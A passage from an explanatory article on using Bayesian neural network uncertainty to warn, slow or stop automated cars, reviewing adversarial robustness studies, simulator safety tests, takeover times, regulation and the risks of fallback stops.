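| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 93.0% | 5.4% |
| Mean-field inference | 99.2% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% |
| Ordinary network | 99.3% | 1.1% | 92.3% | 8.0% |

A perturbation of 0.3 is easy to see, but on CIFAR-10 photographs, perturbations of at most 8/255 reduced accuracy to about 5% for dropout and mean-field inference. With smaller perturbations, Feng and colleagues again found no significant difference between Bayesian and ordinary networks. Poor approximation of the posterior cannot fully explain these failures, because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo failed too. Practical networks also have finite width and some remaining error, and real images do not lie on a flat subspace.

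A less informed attacker may still find a BNN harder to fool. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) report that BNNs were much more robust when the attacks were designed against an ordinary network. The benefit remained when only the weights after a fixed feature extractor were random, an arrangement like that of the 2019 driving controllers. This is relevant if an attacker cannot obtain the car's network, but it is not evidence of resistance to one who can.

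According to Feng and colleagues, adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training set, is the only defence whose measured robustness has lasted. Certificates such as those of Wicker and colleagues can rule out every attack within a region of inputs, but so far only for very small changes to images.

### Uncertainty as a target

Even if an attack changes the steering, a rise in uncertainty could still warn the driver. Smith and Gal argued in 2018 that epistemic uncertainty from dropout can reveal attacked images. Feng and colleagues found errors in the code for that study too. After correcting them, they found that detection was no better than chance and that epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty.

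In one detection test, half of the images were clean and half attacked, and the network rejected the images it was most uncertain about first. The score is the accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and the worst possible detector 12.5%. On digits, dropout scored 25% even though the attack targeted only accuracy, because the network tended to be less uncertain about attacked images than clean ones and so rejected more of the clean ones first. When images with random noise of the same size replaced the attacked ones, every method scored above 98% on digits.

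An attacker can also target the uncertainty itself, since it is a differentiable function of the same pixels. When the attack went on to reduce uncertainty, the score on digits fell to 20% for mean-field inference but only to 60% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, whose uncertainty still gave some warning. On clothing, the score for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo fell to 41%, worse than random rejection.

Deliberate perturbation also weakens the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Feng and colleagues mixed images of digits with images of clothing and altered only the clothing, so that a network trained on digits became less uncertain about it. The detection score fell from 84% to 20% for dropout and from 84% to 47% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

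These tests concern image classification, and an attack on a moving car would have to work over many frames and from changing distances. In principle, though, the same kind of attack applies to any driving uncertainty measure that responds smoothly to the pixels. An attacker can lower the measure to suppress a warning when the steering is wrong, or raise it to make the car brake on a clear road.

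## Acting on uncertainty while the car drives

A warning is useful only if responding to it makes the car drive more safely. Recorded drives cannot show whether it does, because the next image in a recording depends on the human driver's steering, not the network's.

Suppose a network turns the wheels half a degree too far left on every image of a straight road. On a recording, the error stays at half a degree. In closed loop, a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase would drift 2.6 metres to the left over 40 metres of road, enough to leave its lane. On the way, it would encounter views of the road that the recording doesn't contain, so the recording can't be used to measure how uncertain the network would be there.

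Michelmore and colleagues gave a similar reason in 2019 for setting warning thresholds using data from the controller's own drives. Held-out images come from someone else's driving, and the controller under test may almost never reach the same positions.

Responding to uncertainty also changes the risks of the drive. For example, slowing from 30 mph to 20 mph cuts a car's braking distance by more than half, which makes a later steering error less dangerous, but it can also create a danger from traffic behind.

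### Probabilistic safety

Michelmore and colleagues describe a drive as a sequence of states. Each state lists the position, speed and acceleration of the car and of everything around it. The controller receives a camera image of the state and returns a command, and the state then changes, partly at random. For a controller π, a set X of safe states and a horizon of T steps, probabilistic safety is

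η₁ = P( the state at step k is in X for every k from 0 to T | π )

A drive counts as unsafe if the car leaves X at any step, even if it later recovers. Extending the horizon can therefore lower η₁ but never raise it.

The share of simulated drives that stay in X is an estimate of η₁. With 738 independent drives, the sampling bound limits the error to 0.05 at 95% confidence.

That margin is wide for an event as serious as a collision. If all 738 drives are safe, the exact binomial calculation gives a tighter upper bound on the failure probability of about 0.4%, or one drive in 250, at 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence that fewer than one drive in 100,000 fails would take about 300,000 simulated drives without a failure.

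The definition also doesn't measure progress, so a car that never leaves a safe starting position has a probabilistic safety of 1. The safety estimate for a controller that may stop when uncertain therefore needs to come with the share of drives it completed.

### An obstacle on a straight road

The 2019 experiments used the CARLA simulator and the modified PilotNet, which steered using 64 × 48 pixel greyscale images from one front camera. Michelmore and colleagues collected training data by driving manually and using CARLA's autopilot. The data covered a straight road, a straight road with a stationary vehicle, and a right turn at a roundabout, all in the simulator's "clear noon" weather. The researchers trained controllers with each of their three inference methods.

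In the obstacle test, the car started 40 metres from a stationary vehicle. Michelmore and colleagues first let it drive without any warning system and watched how its uncertainty changed. Mutual information rose sharply as the car approached the obstacle. They then chose thresholds meant to catch a similar peak on later drives:

| Measures on the current image | Response |
|---|---|
| Decision confidence below 0.6 | Brake and tell the operator to take control |
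| Decision confidence from 0.6 to just under 0.7 | Slow down and alert the operator |
| Decision confidence of 0.7 or more, mutual information above 0.45 | Slow down |
| Decision confidence of 0.7 or more, mutual information of 0.45 or less | Carry on |

The third row covers cases where a minority of the weight samples give high probability to a different bin from the majority. Suppose there are two bins, left and right. Three-quarters of the weight samples give left a probability of 0.99, and the rest give right a probability of 0.99. Decision confidence is 0.75, which triggers nothing by itself, but mutual information is 0.51 nats, so the car slows down.

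With the mean-field controller, probabilistic safety in unfamiliar conditions was 0.00 without the warning system and 0.90 with it, each within 0.05. In the controller's training setting, probabilistic safety was 1.00 with the warning system on, and the car never stopped for help.

Without warnings, almost every unfamiliar drive ended badly, so even a rule that always stopped the car after 20 metres would have scored close to 1.00. But that rule would also have stopped the car in the familiar setting. The uncertainty measures distinguished the two settings, which is evidence that they provided useful information.

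This evidence comes from only one stationary obstacle, however, and the thresholds came from watching the car approach it. Although new drives can give a valid estimate for thresholds fixed beforehand, they cannot show that those thresholds work for a pedestrian or a car crossing the road. A stronger test would set the thresholds on one kind of obstacle and try them on several others. Michelmore and colleagues don't specify how the unfamiliar conditions differed from training, or how much each of the three warnings contributed.

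The score appears to treat a stopped car as safe, so it leaves out what happens when the operator takes control. The test scene, as described, has no traffic behind the car.

The guarantee covers only the simulated scenario, with its particular road, starting distance and weather. It does not establish that the simulator resembles a real road, a problem regulators have begun to address. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the first global regulation for fully automated driving requires manufacturers' virtual testing tools to meet strict credibility criteria. It also requires track tests, trials on real roads and monitoring after the cars are in use.

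### The roundabout in different weather

In the second test, the car started about 10 metres before a roundabout and had to take the first exit while staying between two boundaries. Michelmore and colleagues trained its controller on the autopilot's drives in clear weather at noon and tested it in other weather too.

| Approximate posterior | Probabilistic safety across all weather (±0.05) |
|---|---|
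| Mean-field variational inference | 0.91 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.766 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.58 |

Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training weather. It scored 0.87 before rain was included, and it failed badly in the rain. The mean-field controller mostly failed by veering into the centre lane. Michelmore and colleagues attribute the failures of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to the wide variance of its predictions.

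These averages depend on how often each kind of weather occurred in the test. If dropout failed on every rainy drive, rain made up a third of the drives, since 0.87 × 2/3 = 0.58. With rain on a tenth of the drives, the same controller would have scored 0.78. The ranking is also weak evidence about inference methods in general, because the controllers differed in other ways.

More importantly for a warning system, the roundabout results omit the controllers' uncertainty. The dropout controller may have been highly uncertain in the rain, in which case braking could have prevented many of its failures, or it may have left the road with high confidence. Michelmore and colleagues instead propose using low safety scores to decide where to collect more training data. They expect a dropout controller retrained in all weather to score perfectly, but did not test this.

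### Scaling the speed of a racing car

Manchingal and colleagues used a network's uncertainty to adjust the speed of a real racing car. The car follows courses marked with coloured cones, and a conventional planner chooses its path from a map of the cones. A separate network uses the camera image to classify the road ahead as straight or as an easy, medium or hard turn to the left or right. The entropy of this prediction scales down the planner's target speed.

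On 184 test images, the ordinary network classified 67.9% correctly, the Laplace bridge BNN 56.5%, and a random-set network 75.5%. With only three classes (left, straight and right), the BNN's accuracy rose to 82.6%, slightly above the ordinary network's 81.1%. So most of the BNN's mistakes were about how sharp a turn was. The training set had fewer than 600 images, excluding those kept for validation, so the comparison is weak evidence of how BNNs would perform with more data.

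A random-set network can assign probability to a group of classes without dividing it among them. For example, it might give 0.6 to "left-medium" alone and 0.4 to the pair "left-medium or left-hard". To compute an entropy, one splits the 0.4 equally between the two classes, which gives "left-medium" 0.8 and "left-hard" 0.2.

Only the random-set network controlled the car. It had five speed levels:

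| Entropy | Share of the requested speed |
|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
| 2.6 or more | No throttle |

These thresholds make sense only in bits. With seven classes, entropy can reach 2.81 bits but only 1.95 nats, so in nats the car would never slow down. Even in bits, the rule is permissive. If the network splits its probability equally among four layouts, such as straight, easy left, hard left and hard right, the entropy is 2 bits and the car keeps its full speed.

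The rule also doesn't account for how dangerous a mistake would be. When the network mistook a hard right turn for an easy left, its average entropy was 2.31, which would reduce the speed to 80%. When it mistook a hard right for a medium right, a much less serious error, the average was 2.45, which would reduce the speed to 60%.

On a regular course, the car followed the requested speed closely for about 35 seconds, then slowed in the more complex turns and sometimes almost stopped. These near-stops may have been false alarms. On a course with fallen and randomly placed cones, entropy often exceeded 2.6 and the slowdowns lasted much longer. This shows that a network's uncertainty can control a real car's speed in real time, but Manchingal and colleagues show only one speed trace per course and do not report whether the slowdowns kept the car on the track.

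### Learning when to hand over control

People chose the thresholds in both studies, but Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018), in *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, had a program learn the threshold. Their dropout BNN steered a simulated one-fifth-scale car at 5 metres per second. When the network's uncertainty passed the threshold, it handed control to the expert it had learned from, a model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a model of the car's motion.

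The program searched for the threshold with the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw several candidate thresholds from a normal distribution.
2. For each candidate, run a drive in which something unfamiliar appears, such as an obstacle.
3. Give the drive one point for every step the BNN keeps control after that moment, plus T points if the drive succeeds, where T is the total number of steps allowed.
4. Keep the best-scoring candidates, fit a new normal distribution to them, and repeat.

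Suppose T is 100 and an obstacle appears at step 40. If the car avoids it, an immediate handover scores 100 and a handover 15 steps later scores 115. A drive that crashes scores at most 60, so delaying the handover lowers the score if it causes a crash. Without the points for keeping control, the best threshold would be zero, and the expert would do all the driving.

The scoring favours the latest handover that still succeeds, which leaves little margin if the next obstacle is harder to detect. The problem is worse for a human driver, who would need several seconds to take over. The expert in these tests was a program with access to the car's full state, and it could take over at once.

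Lee and colleagues report that the car returned control in time to avoid the obstacle, but that uncertainty rose "far later than would be ideal". Changing the threshold cannot fully correct this, because a threshold low enough to trigger before the rise would also trigger on ordinary images. In a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, the network's uncertainty was extremely sensitive to the colour of a new object. A threshold learned with one obstacle may therefore not suit an obstacle of another colour.

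### False alarms per hour

A false alarm rate that looks low for a single image can produce too many false alarms over an hour of driving. If an ordinary image has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the uncertainty threshold, a car that processes 10 images per second will flag 36 ordinary images per hour on average. To average one false alarm every ten hours, the chance per image would have to be 1 in 360,000.

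Consecutive images are similar, so flagged images tend to come in runs. Suppose 1% of ordinary images exceed the threshold, and the image after a flagged one is flagged with probability 0.9. The 360 flagged images per hour then form about 36 separate alarms, each lasting one second on average.

An engineer might require three flagged images in a row before the car brakes. If images were independent, this would cut false alarms to about one every 28 hours. In this example, flagged images come in runs, so the rule only cuts false alarms from 36 to 29 per hour. It also delays every genuine warning by 0.2 seconds, or 2.7 metres at 30 mph. If the car meets one real hazard every 20 hours and the system detects them all, only about one alarm in 580 is genuine.

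The 2019 obstacle test gives little information about false alarms on this scale. The car never stopped in the familiar setting, but the drives were short. If there were 738 drives of five seconds each, they lasted about an hour in total. At 95% confidence, zero false stops in an hour is compatible with an average of up to three per hour.

Michelmore and colleagues describe choosing thresholds as a trade-off between autonomy and safety. One way to make that trade-off explicit is to compare costs. If p is the probability that carrying on leads to a crash, braking is worthwhile when

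p × (cost of a crash) > (1 − p) × (cost of a needless stop)

If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the probability of crashing without braking exceeds about 0.1%. But that probability is not one minus the decision confidence. To estimate it from the confidence, an engineer would need data from many drives on how often a crash follows a given level of confidence. The thresholds of 0.7 and 0.6 did not come from such a calculation.

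### How long a driver needs

An alarm that asks a person to take control must also come early enough. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on takeovers and defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases in which takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, with study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The distributions usually have a long tail of slow drivers, so a system designed for the average driver gives many people too little time.

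At 30 mph, a car covers 36 metres in 2.72 seconds. In the 2019 obstacle test, it would have been less than 4 metres from the obstacle by then, even if the alarm had sounded at the start. An average driver could not have prevented a collision from there, so at that speed the car would have had to brake by itself.

A takeover continues after the driver first steers or brakes. Liang and colleagues compared the time budgets that ten studies recommended with the takeover times in those studies, and found that the budgets were six seconds longer on average. Many experiments give drivers seven seconds in total. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), for example, describes a simulator experiment in which drivers receive a takeover request when the car is seven seconds from a collision ahead. At 30 mph, the car would travel 94 metres in that time. But drivers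 may mistake a much earlier request for a false alarm and ignore it.

Danger often keeps growing after the driver takes over. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers from real cars with driver assistance. They measured time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Of the 2,031 takeovers in which the gap was still closing when the assistance switched off, 78.5% had a lower minimum time to collision in the next five seconds than in the previous five.

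Their formula for its rate of change explains why:

rate of change = −1 + s × b / c²

where s is the gap, c is the closing speed, and b is how much harder the car is braking than the vehicle ahead. With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the time to collision is 3 seconds. It starts to rise only when b exceeds 10²/30, or 3.3 metres per second squared. A driver who has only begun to press the brake has not reached that point. In cases that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off.

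Drivers in this dataset often took over because a situation was already getting worse, so the handover may not have caused the decline. Still, the results suggest that a car that brakes because of uncertainty should not release the brakes as soon as the driver touches a control.

### When a stop is unsafe

Regulators distinguish a gradual handover from an emergency. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. After asking the driver to take over, the system must keep driving. If the driver doesn't respond, it starts braking to a stop, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request, and aims to decelerate at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in those 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking at that limit, so a warning three seconds before a crash is far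 too late for this procedure.

The regulation allows immediate, harder braking when a collision is imminent, meaning that braking at less than 5 metres per second squared cannot avoid it. Low decision confidence does not show that a collision is imminent, so a car that braked hard whenever its weight samples produced conflicting decisions would sometimes make an emergency stop on an empty road.

Such a stop can cause a crash. Suppose another car follows 13.4 metres behind at 30 mph, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If the automated car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the car behind stops about 3 metres short of it. If the automated car also brakes at 7, the car behind hits it. Braking more gently avoids the collision, but the automated car then needs the warning about 10 metres earlier.

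A car that stops in the wrong place can also cause harm. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of driverless cars whose stops caused problems. In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco and blocked narrow streets. In 2026 one stopped near a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas, and obstructed an ambulance. The paper does not give the rate of such incidents, and most of the stops probably had nothing to do with Bayesian uncertainty. But the 2019 score appears to count every stop as a safe outcome, and these incidents are a reason not to.

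A fallback stop is usually called a minimal risk manoeuvre. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre performed without analysing the surroundings should not be called one. This is a particular problem for a controller that stops because it cannot interpret the camera image, since it may need the same image to find a safe place to stop. The usual reasons for such a manoeuvre are system failures and leaving the conditions the system was designed for. *Automated vehicles* (2026) adds events that designers did not consider. Unfamiliar scenes that raise epistemic uncertainty are often events of this kind, so engineers cannot prepare a specific response to each one.

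In its proposal *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out that the global rules for automated driving, then in draft, did not require manufacturers to report a completed fallback stop in an unsafe location, so official reports may miss such stops.

A car can also look for a safe way to continue. *AutoAgent0* describes a system that generates recovery paths, checks them and follows one that passes, while watching for new hazards. It returns to normal driving once it finds an acceptable ordinary plan. If no path passes, the car brakes as a last resort, and the braking does not have to pass the same check.
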